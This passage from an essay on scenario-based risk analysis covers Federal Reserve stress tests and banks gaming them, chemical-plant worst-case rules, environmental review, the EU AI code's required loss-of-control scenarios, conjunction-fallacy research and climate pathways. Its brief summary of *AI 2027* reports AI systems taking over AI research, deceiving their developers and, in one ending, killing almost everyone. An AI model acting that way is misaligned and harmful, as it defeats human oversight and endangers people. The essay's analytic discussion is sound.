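$$(12\% - 7\%) + \frac{5}{1000} = 5.5\%$$

The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 percent. The invented bank must hold its buffer of 5.5 percent on top of a basic minimum of 4.5 percent, for a total of 10 percent, or $100 billion. (The largest banks face a further surcharge.) The invented bank has $20 billion more than required. If its capital fell below $100 billion, it would face limits on dividends and bonuses.

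The staff calculate how much a bank would lose if the scenario occurred and turn that loss directly into a legal requirement, without using a probability at any step. The bank must hold capital against the result, whereas the insurers who had to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta only reported a figure.

### What a pass means

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks in that year's test stayed above their minimum requirements. In the scenario, they lost more than $708 billion on loans, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. According to the announcement, the results "confirmed that large banks are well positioned to weather a severe recession".

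The test shows that, according to the central bank's own models, these banks would survive one particular recession if it began on a particular date. A reader could easily take this to mean that the banks are safe. Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test also leaves out contagion, the spread of trouble from one large bank to others. The models are supposed to be cautious elsewhere to compensate, but nobody can say exactly how much caution would be enough.

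A bank can also have enough capital and be badly run. Until 2020, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan because it thought the bank's risk management was poor, even if the bank had passed the numerical test. Banks complained that this was subjective, and the Federal Reserve moved the assessment into its ordinary bank examinations. The yearly test became more predictable, but it no longer covers risk management.

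Defenders of stress tests reasonably reply that capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank that raises capital to survive a property crash can use the same money after a cyberattack. Barr says that large banks' capital ratios have risen from roughly 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the financial crisis, and he partly credits the tests, though regulators also tightened other capital rules in those years. The argument is weaker for more specialised protection. A wider spillway helps a dam in a flood but does nothing if the power station fails. So choosing the wrong scenario matters less when the resulting protection also helps in many others.

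### Publishing the test in advance

For years the Federal Reserve published its scenarios and a description of its models, but not enough detail for banks to reproduce the results. Banking associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios before the Federal Reserve uses them to set a legal requirement. The same month, the Federal Reserve announced that it would publish its models. In late 2025 it proposed to release the equations and ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.

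According to the proposal, outside experts could find mistakes, banks could plan their lending if they knew how much capital each activity would require, and investors could judge the banks better. People might also have more confidence that officials had not adjusted a secret model to get the result they wanted.

Barr, who voted against the proposal, compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. Even without it, he says, some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have become prohibitive as a real recession approached. The contracts therefore improved the banks' test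 results without making them much safer. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

Barr also expects banks to comment mostly on models that overstate their losses, since they have no reason to point out models that understate them. If officials respond mainly to these complaints, the test will become easier over time. According to Barr, the first set of proposed changes to the models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve replied that a change to its income model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relies on banks' own estimates.

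The Federal Reserve acknowledged many of the dangers that Barr described. It conceded that banks might move into activities whose risks the models underestimate, or briefly reduce their risks around the test date, which bankers call window dressing. It also conceded that the test could become outdated if every important change required public comment. To limit gaming, it proposed to test each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September, before the scenario was published, instead of 31 December, although the data would be three months older. It still concluded that the benefits justified the drawbacks, but Barr complained that it had not tried to estimate how far gaming would lower capital.

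Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. Banks would hold a fixed buffer, probably 2.5 percent for most and more for the largest traders. Officials could then change the scenarios as often as they liked without publishing them first. He admits that a fixed buffer would fit individual banks less well, and he would let officials set special requirements in exceptional cases. In a statement reported by Banking Dive, Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, called this poor policy that would abandon the progress towards transparency.

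In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the existing buffers until 2027 so it could consider public comments before calculating new ones. The June results therefore changed no bank's requirement. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because the frozen buffers were out of date.

The Federal Reserve (2026) made the reforms final on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1. Barr dissented again. The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The public will comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a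 year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two most recent results. If the invented bank's ratio fell by 5 points one year and 3 the next, its buffer in the second year would be 4.5 percent, including dividends, instead of 3.5 percent. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year movements in requirements by about half without materially changing total requirements.

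Whether publishing a scenario does harm depends on how an institution can pass the test. A dam owner who knows the flood in advance can pass only by enabling the dam to release more water, which is what the government wants. A bank may be able to pass by buying a contract that it will not be able to afford when it needs it. Keeping the scenario secret makes this harder, but it also hides the regulator's mistakes. Using two market shocks instead of one is probably a modest improvement, since a bank that protects itself against one may still be exposed to the other.

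### Shared blind spots and reverse stress tests

A common test can also lead institutions to make the same mistake. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model underestimates losses on office buildings by half. If every bank relied on its own model, some would notice the danger and lend less. But if the official model is used to set their capital requirements, all of them have a reason to lend more to office owners, and they may all get into trouble at the same time. The Federal Reserve calls this a "model monoculture" in its proposal and lists it among the drawbacks of disclosure. Barr adds that banks may spend less on their own risk management once they can manage their risks to suit the official test.

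More scenarios would help. While Barr was in charge of supervision, the Federal Reserve ran extra ones that did not affect capital requirements, including one that combined high inflation with a stagnant economy and another in which large financial firms other than banks failed. But officials chose all of these scenarios, so all of them could omit a danger the officials had not thought of.

In a reverse stress test, a firm assumes that it has failed and identifies events that could have caused the failure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, recommended the method in 2009, and since 2010 Britain has required many financial firms to use it. These firms must identify the circumstances in which their business would no longer be viable.

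The invented bank has capital of $120 billion and a basic minimum of $45 billion, so it would breach the minimum if it lost more than $75 billion. It loses only $50 billion in the official test's recession. For a reverse stress test, its staff ask what could make it lose more than $75 billion, and they notice its $320 billion of long-term government bonds. In the official test these bonds seem to protect the bank, because interest rates usually fall in a recession, which raises the bonds' value. But if rates rose sharply, the bonds might lose a quarter of their value. If depositors then withdrew their money and the bank had to sell the bonds, it would lose $80 billion. No recession scenario with falling rates would have revealed this risk, however severe it was.

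The method works because the staff look at how their own bank makes money and what it depends on. Officials who write one scenario for 32 banks cannot do this in the same detail. The Basel Committee thought the method especially useful for business that seems to offer an exceptionally good return for its risk, and for new products that have never been through a crisis. Past data are most likely to understate the risk in these areas.

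Planners who ask only how the dam wall could fail will not think of the landslide. If they start from a flooded city and list everything that could flood it, they have a better chance of noticing the landslide. This method resembles engineers' fault trees, but planners don't have to assign a probability to any branch.

A reverse stress test still depends on the imagination and honesty of the people who run it. Managers may prefer to name a disaster so extreme that nobody would expect them to prepare for it, such as the collapse of the whole financial system. They may also stop after finding one route to failure when there are several. And because each bank studies its own weaknesses, officials cannot easily compare the results or use them to set capital requirements. The method is therefore better as an addition to a common test than as a replacement.

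### A formula for the worst case at a chemical plant

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Congress responded in 1990 with a law on chemical accidents, and in 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency issued the Risk Management Program rule under that law. The rule requires companies that hold more than a threshold amount of certain dangerous chemicals to estimate the effects of a worst-case release. It defines that release by a formula, so companies and officials do not have to agree on what the worst case is.

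For a poisonous gas, the company assumes that the largest amount it keeps in any single vessel or pipe escapes in ten minutes. It also assumes a light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which keep the cloud concentrated. The company can allow for a barrier that works without power or people, such as a wall, if it would survive the accident, but not for an alarm, a pump or an operator. It then calculates how far the gas would travel before the concentration fell to a specified level, draws a circle of that radius around the plant and estimates how many people live inside.

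Suppose a plant has one tank with 60 tonnes of chlorine and another with 40. Its worst-case release is 60 tonnes in ten minutes. The company does not have to explain how a tank could empty so quickly, and it cannot avoid the calculation by arguing that its tanks never leak.

The result affects how strictly the agency regulates the plant. A plant can qualify for lighter duties if the circle contains no homes, schools, workplaces or other public places, and if the plant has had no serious accident affecting people outside it in the past five years. Other plants must also analyse at least one accident that is more likely than the worst case, and in that analysis they may take alarms and pumps into account. The worst case shows how far the harm could reach, but the more likely accident is often more useful to the fire brigade.

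The number of people in the circle is not an estimate of deaths. Wind carries a cloud in one direction, so a single release would cover only part of the circle, and some people in its path would escape or take shelter. A newspaper that reported the number as the likely death toll would give its readers an illusion of quantifiability, even though the company had followed the formula correctly.

A company can improve its result by replacing the 60-tonne tank with two 30-tonne tanks. The other existing tank would then be the largest, and the worst-case release would fall from 60 tonnes to 40. This is a real improvement if tanks fail one at a time. But the plant still holds 100 tonnes, and the formula ignores the possibility that an earthquake could break all three tanks. More tanks also mean more valves and pipes, and so perhaps more small leaks. If the company instead keeps less chlorine and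 orders it more often, part of the danger moves to the roads and railways.

In 1999, Congress restricted access to the worst-case analyses after warnings that terrorists could use them to choose targets, a different problem from the one publication raised for banks. People can still read them under supervision in government reading rooms, but the agency does not post them all online.

### Worst cases in environmental review

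A chlorine tank's capacity limits how much can leak, but nothing similar limits the harm people can imagine from a new port or a pesticide. American agencies discovered this under a 1978 rule. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote the rules for these studies. If an agency could not obtain important information, or could not do so at a reasonable cost, and wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was.

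The rule had no formula, so courts had to decide what counted as the worst case. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court considered plans for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. It ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay. That was a definite event, but in other cases it was less clear where an agency could stop, because a critic could always add another misfortune to the scenario.

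The council withdrew the requirement in 1986. It still wanted agencies to disclose what they did not know, but it had concluded that worst-case analysis was an unproductive way to do this and bred "endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency had to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the reasonably foreseeable effects using methods that scientists generally accept. Catastrophes counted as reasonably foreseeable even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture", and stayed within reason.

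This is an attractive compromise because it requires evidence about how a catastrophe could happen but not a reliable probability. Geologists who find a crack in the hillside above a reservoir can support a landslide scenario without knowing when the hill will move. The rule excluded scenarios without such evidence. But some real dangers also lack evidence at first, and the rule gave agencies no reason to look for those dangers.

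The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents said it had not properly studied the effects, including those on a herd of mule deer. An appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis, reasoning that the 1978 rule had only written down what the courts already required under the Act. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act does not require a worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to change its rule, since the old one could distort decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

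The 1986 wording survived in some form for almost four decades. In 2022 Farber proposed using it as a template for guidance on catastrophic risks, partly because courts had already interpreted it. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to propose withdrawing its environmental-review regulations, and it removed them all, effective 11 April 2025. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and individual agencies have their own procedures, but the council no longer has a rule for all of them stating that an unlikely catastrophe can count as foreseeable.

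### Scenarios in the European AI code

The European Union has left the choice of scenarios to the companies it regulates. Companies can use its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to identify the systemic risks from its model and develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each. The company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

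Every company must consider whether its model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether people could lose control of it, whether it could assist serious cyberattacks, and whether it could manipulate people harmfully on a large scale. The company must also look for other systemic risks.

The company then uses its scenarios to model each risk and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a range or a verbal grade such as "moderate". The company compares its assessment with criteria it set in advance for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The code therefore treats scenarios as a step towards estimating a risk, much as Touzet and colleagues recommend, though it does not require numerical probabilities. It has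 no pass-or-fail test based on surviving a particular scenario.

One argument for this flexibility is that AI models change quickly, so a scenario that officials wrote two years ago might leave out an ability that a new model has. Companies that write their own scenarios are also less likely to all miss the same risk, though they still may if their staff read the same research. But the code loses much of what makes fixed scenarios useful. A company can choose scenarios that its existing safeguards handle well, and the AI Office would have to argue that the choice was not "appropriate". If two companies report different levels of risk, officials may not be able to tell whether the models differ or only the scenarios.

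The AI Office could ask every company to analyse one common scenario for each compulsory subject, in addition to the company's own scenarios. This would make the results easier to compare, but companies might adjust their models and safeguards to do well in those common scenarios, as some banks did with their recession contracts.

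## Why a vivid scenario can make a risk seem measured

A company that follows the European code writes its scenarios first and then estimates how probable the harm is. The order matters because a story of how something could happen tends to make people think it more likely. Readers can also mistake a scenario's exact figures for a measurement of the risk, even when they don't change their minds about how likely it is. This is the illusion of quantifiability. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on how detail affects judgments of likelihood, but the evidence for the illusion of quantifiability comes mostly from individual cases.

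### How a cause makes an event seem more likely

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

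At least one of these averages must be wrong. Every future that contains both events also contains a suspension, so the two together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The same forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. In a similar study of 245 Canadian students, the average estimate was 2.2 percent for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. Respondents in both studies chose from nine broad categories, ranging from "less than 0.01 percent" to "50 percent or more", so the direction of the effect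 is more reliable than its size.

Tversky and Kahneman think people notice how well one event explains another and let this influence their estimate of how often the two occur together. To test this, they told students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58 percent chose it. When the second option instead said that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29 percent chose it. Heart attacks and men over 55 were as common as before, but Mr G.'s age did not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

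A motive can have the same effect. Other students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. Only 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the finding included a motive, that he had killed the employee to keep him from talking to the police. In similar problems, adding a motive made an act seem more probable if the motive was reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and not something people would have thought of unprompted, which is the kind of cause a good scenario writer looks for.

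Stories also lead people to overestimate events that happen by one route and underestimate events that can happen by many. Suppose that in one scenario a dam fails in five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the last. The story may sound convincing, but its probability is only about 33 percent. Suppose instead that the dam has ten independent weak points, each with a 5 percent chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent, but no single story covers all the ways this could happen, and each weak point looks safe on its own.

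Adding detail to a scenario can raise or lower people's estimate of its probability, depending partly on how they make the estimate. People who judge the story as a whole may find it more believable with every added cause, while those who divide it into premises and multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith did for AI, get a smaller number with every premise.

### Reminders and misunderstandings

A defender of scenarios could say that nobody in Istanbul made a mistake. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those asked only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, whose government had imposed martial law seven months earlier. If so, the mention of an invasion was a useful reminder to the others. On this view, the 0.14 percent estimate was too low, and the scenario moved people closer to the truth.

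This may be partly right, since we can't tell from the averages which estimate was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will think of higher prices anyway, which fits the idea that the scenario acts as a reminder. But a reminder of Poland should raise the estimate for a suspension of relations from any cause, and it cannot make a suspension with an invasion more probable than a suspension with or without one.

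People also make the mistake when they have both questions in front of them. In another version of the health survey, 147 students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second. Among more advanced students who had taken a statistics course, 28 percent made the mistake.

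Planners can keep the benefit of the reminder by asking for both probabilities after everyone has read the scenario. A forecaster who still puts the invasion and suspension together at 0.47 percent must then put the suspension at 0.47 percent or more, so the scenario's probability sets a lower bound for the broader event. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios, along with stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen.

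Another objection is that people misunderstand the question. They may read "over 55 and has had a heart attack" as asking what share of men over 55 have had one. When the researchers asked a new group that question directly, the average answer was 59 percent. The students who made the mistake had given an average of 45 percent for the original question, so they were not simply answering the other one, though it may have influenced them.

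"Probable" might also mean something like "informative" to many people. In conversation, a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation is often more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, even though it is more likely to be wrong. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word and offered a bet. Students chose a sequence of colors that would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter sequence did too. But the longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 percent of those who played for real money chose it.

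Wording still makes a large difference. When students estimated how many of 100 men had suffered heart attacks, instead of what percentage, the share who committed the fallacy fell from 65 to 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55 before considering how many were that age and had suffered a heart attack. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig later argued that such counts eliminate the fallacy. He and Kahneman tested the claim in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still found the fallacy under some wordings.

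Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the mistake, so its frequency in their experiments does not show how often planners make it. But professional forecasters and people betting real money have made it too, which makes it hard to dismiss as confusion about the wording. Counting cases is a partial remedy. A planner can imagine 1,000 valleys like the one below the dam and ask how many would flood in a year, but it is harder to imagine 1,000 Cold Wars.

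### Dividing one future into many

Unpacking an event means dividing it into more specific possibilities. If the list is complete and the possibilities don't overlap, their probabilities should add up to the probability of the whole event. People's estimates for the parts often add up to more than that, because each part seems possible when they think about it alone.

Philip Tetlock, who ran the long-range forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders, tried this with experts around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, summarises the exercise from Tetlock's book. When experts considered only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities to many detailed scenarios, which combined factors such as separatist election victories, the referendum result, an economic downturn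 and the level of ill feeling. Only one of these scenarios could happen, but their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily see the case for different outcomes, were usually better forecasters than his "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. In this exercise, however, the foxes did worse. Their probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1, perhaps because people who can see how many different things might happen find it hard to call any of them unlikely.

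Rescaling the probabilities of scenarios to total 100 percent does not correct the distortion that the scenarios introduced. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 30 percent chance of breaking up. She then reads five stories in which it breaks up and gives each 16 percent, for a total of 80, and three in which it survives and gives each 26 percent, for a total of 78. All eight add up to 158 percent. If she divides every figure by 1.58, the chance of a break-up becomes 51 percent. She may have learned nothing new about Quebec, and her estimate may have risen only because someone wrote more stories about a break-up than about survival.

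The experts in Tetlock's exercise made such an adjustment, but the foxes usually didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes without making the hedgehogs more open-minded. This is a problem for scenario planning, which is supposed to help people consider more futures. It is especially a problem for anyone who wants to assign each future a probability, because those probabilities have to add up to 100%, a constraint Shell's planners never faced.

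Tetlock and Mellers later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In the first year, the team randomly assigned volunteers to a short course in probability, a short course in scenarios, or no training. The probability course taught people to start with how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The scenario course taught them to imagine more futures and warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The volunteers trained in probability made more accurate forecasts than those trained in scenarios. The questions concerned world politics over the following months, so the result applies to estimating familiar kinds of events. The experiment didn't test whether scenarios help planners notice a danger they would otherwise have missed.

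### When people ignore probability

A frightening outcome can make people almost indifferent to its probability, even when they are told the exact figure. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine that they might lose $20 or get an electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. When the chance rose from 1 to 99 percent, the typical payment to avoid the loss rose from $1 to $18, while the payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

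Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect and argues that it leads the public to demand action against terrifying but very unlikely dangers. The shock experiment suggests that it can also lead people to do too little about likely ones, since participants offered to pay only a little more to avoid an almost certain shock than to avoid a remote one. Residents who have just watched a film of their city under water may want the same protection whether the annual chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. They may have ignored the chance rather than overestimated it.

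Imagining a shock is very different from making a real decision about a dam, and officials usually have time for calculation and debate. But readers may not take a probability into account just because a scenario includes one.

### Exact figures in a terrorism scenario

Each year the US Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose in one imagined terrorist attack. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta, with a named street corner and a wind speed. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives the insurers' answers to the nearest tenth of a million dollars. The losses total about $10.1 billion. The federal government would at first pay about $4.5 billion of that, then recover the money through surcharges on businesses' insurance.

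The Treasury wants to know how the scheme would divide a large loss between insurers and the government, and an exact scenario helps with that. An insurer needs the location of the bomb to find out which of its customers are nearby, and insurers all need to assume the same bomb so that their estimated losses can be added together.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes an even more precise scenario, in which terrorists seize a cargo plane at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and blow it up over a group of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. It gives the explosion's coordinates to six decimal places, or within about 10 centimetres, but its height only as "approximately 70 meters". A simultaneous cyberattack shuts down a large cloud-computing company. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, and the rest over the following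 days. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that 40 percent of the workers they cover in the impact zone die. It does not give a probability for the attack or ask insurers for one.

These are the insurers' combined estimates for the four most recent questions, including those in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026):

| Year | Place of the imagined attack | Estimated loss |
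|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Ashburn | $14.6 billion |

The estimated loss rose almost tenfold between 2025 and 2026 because the Treasury asked about a different attack, so the increase doesn't measure a change in terrorism risk. To turn the Ashburn loss into an average yearly cost, we would have to multiply it by the annual chance of the attack. The cost is $14.6 million a year if that chance is 1 in 1,000 and $146,000 if it is 1 in 100,000, but the scenario gives no basis for choosing between these probabilities.

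The decimal places also make the conditional loss look better known than it is. Small insurers do not have to answer, and the estimates leave out legal claims against businesses, which made up about 12 percent of insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. For Ashburn, the totals for cyber losses and for all other losses add up to about $90 million less than the combined total, perhaps because some insurers applied their deductibles differently when they combined the policies. That gap hardly matters for the Treasury's purpose, but it is 900 times the smallest amount the tables show.

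The 2026 report also includes a different kind of estimate, from a computer model that the Federal Insurance Office ran to simulate thousands of possible cyberattacks and their frequencies. Such a model can produce an average annual loss, or the loss that insurers should expect to exceed in 1 year out of 100. These figures are meant to measure risk, although the assumed frequencies can be disputed. Both kinds of estimate appear in dollars in the same chapter, so readers have to remember which ones include a probability. There is no evidence here that any official or insurer has confused the two.

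Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to add the missing probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and an independent team estimate their likelihood and cost. Separating the teams is sensible, because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to believe it. But Carpenter and colleagues also recommend stories rich in causal detail, which is what made a Soviet invasion followed by a diplomatic break seem more likely in Istanbul. They expect their process to hold down the probabilities people give to implausible stories. It might if the underwriters also estimated the probability of the broader event each time and checked that the story's probability was no higher, though reading the story could still influence their estimates.

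### A climate pathway that became a forecast

The confusion is easier to document in climate research. In 2011 scientists developed four pathways for greenhouse gases to give different climate models the same starting assumptions. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the extra 8.5 watts of energy it would trap per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, its designers intended it as a "very high baseline" for emissions, not a forecast, with warming of nearly 5°C above preindustrial temperatures.

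In this field, a baseline is a future without policies to limit climate change. There are many such futures, and "very high" meant that RCP8.5 was near the top of the range. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers comparing action with inaction often used it for inaction and called it "business as usual". Many readers took this to mean the future to expect. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that scientists, policymakers and journalists were presenting an unlikely, high-risk future as the probable one.

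The models' numerical results made it easy to mistake a scenario for a prediction. A model run on RCP8.5 can give a region's temperature or the sea level for every decade to 2100, but all of these results are conditional on the emissions the scenario assumes. If a city's planners read that the sea will rise by a certain amount "under RCP8.5" and leave those two words out of their own report, they turn a conditional result into a prediction.

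Some defended RCP8.5 as useful to scientists whether or not it comes true, because a large rise in greenhouse gases makes their effects easier to distinguish from the climate's natural variation. Others defended it as realistic. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 percent of the pathway, and argued that it was still a good guide to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters disagreed, partly because fossil fuel emissions were already below the pathway.

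High warming is also possible with lower emissions, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The IAMC, an organisation of climate-policy modellers, writes in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even under the new, lower high-end scenario. A study of how crops would fare in a world 4°C warmer is therefore still useful, but it needs correcting if it follows RCP8.5 in giving 2100 as the date when the world will be that warm.

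In April 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios for climate models dropped the most extreme one. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends. The new scenarios will contribute to the next IPCC report, expected in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

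Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, but they decline to give probabilities because that would require judgements that many in their field do not share. They admit that plausibility is subjective and that the real future may lie outside their range. They also judge each scenario as if climate change did no damage to the economy, an assumption that matters most for the hottest futures. So the new scenarios do not measure the likelihood of any level of warming either. The highest is meant to be "as high as plausible", and the group expects people to consider it less likely than the middle ones.

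The boundary has already moved again. Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, reports in *The Retreat Continues* that the highest scenario in the final version, published in July, has less than half that pathway's carbon dioxide.

Some people treated the retirement of RCP8.5 as a failed forecast. Eos reports that President Trump wrote in May that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. A group within an international research project made the decision, not the IPCC. The group had written that the scenario's emissions *have become* implausible, which allows that they were plausible in 2011. Some scientists doubted even then that RCP8.5 could happen, but slower growth in emissions since 2011 does not prove them right.

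Others saw the decision as a sign of success. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, the climate scientist King (2026) credits action on climate change. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* agrees that there has been progress but warns against measuring it from RCP8.5. In an average future without climate policy, the world would have warmed by about 3.5°C by 2100. Policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C from that level. Measuring from RCP8.5 gives a reduction of 1.7°C, which exaggerates the progress because it treats that pathway as the expected future. People who made the same assumption in the past exaggerated the danger.

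### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a research group called the AI Futures Project, has also been read as a forecast, with more reason. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe, sometimes month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone. The authors called the scenario their best guess at what such a future might look like. But 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and their median estimates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, can call it the most likely year while still thinking there is an 80 percent chance that 2027 is wrong.

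In early 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, two years of the story would take about three. Few scenario writers grade themselves in public, and this is a real test of the early part of the scenario. But it tests the speed of things people can count, such as scores on standard tests of AI systems. It is much weaker evidence about whether later systems would deceive their developers, or whether governments would respond as they do in the story. Accurate early chapters may make the endings more convincing to readers, although the endings rest on separate assumptions that nobody has yet been able to check.

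## Whether a set of scenarios can be complete

Planners can judge every scenario on their list correctly and still get the risk badly wrong because of an event that isn't on it. At the dam above the city, the three listed scenarios add up to an average of 0.3 deaths a year. Suppose the planners then learn that a hillside could slide into the reservoir and push a wave over the wall. They put the annual chance at 0.0001 and the toll at 10,000 deaths, which adds

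$$0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 1$$

death a year on average. The total rises from 0.3 to 1.3, and the annual chance of losing at least 10,000 people rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Every earlier figure was correct. The planners could have spent years refining their estimates for the gates and the fault without getting any closer to the true total. A wave of this kind killed about 2,000 people below the Vajont dam in Italy in 1963, and the dam itself stayed standing.

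A scenario set is complete if it leaves out no course of events that matters to the decision. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* argued that no risk analysis can meet this standard, because the list of things that could happen is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about risk analysis but did not accept it as a reason to avoid building reactors, because any alternative would need its own risk analysis, which would also be incomplete. This is true, but one analysis may leave out more than another. Engineers have probably seen more of the ways a power station can fail when its type has been running for a century than when it is the first of its kind.

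### Adding a category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is the residual category, an entry for every scenario the rest of the list does not describe. This makes the list logically complete, since anything that happens must fall under either a named scenario or "other". But a list with only two entries, "earthquake" and "everything else", is also logically complete, and it would be almost useless to the city.

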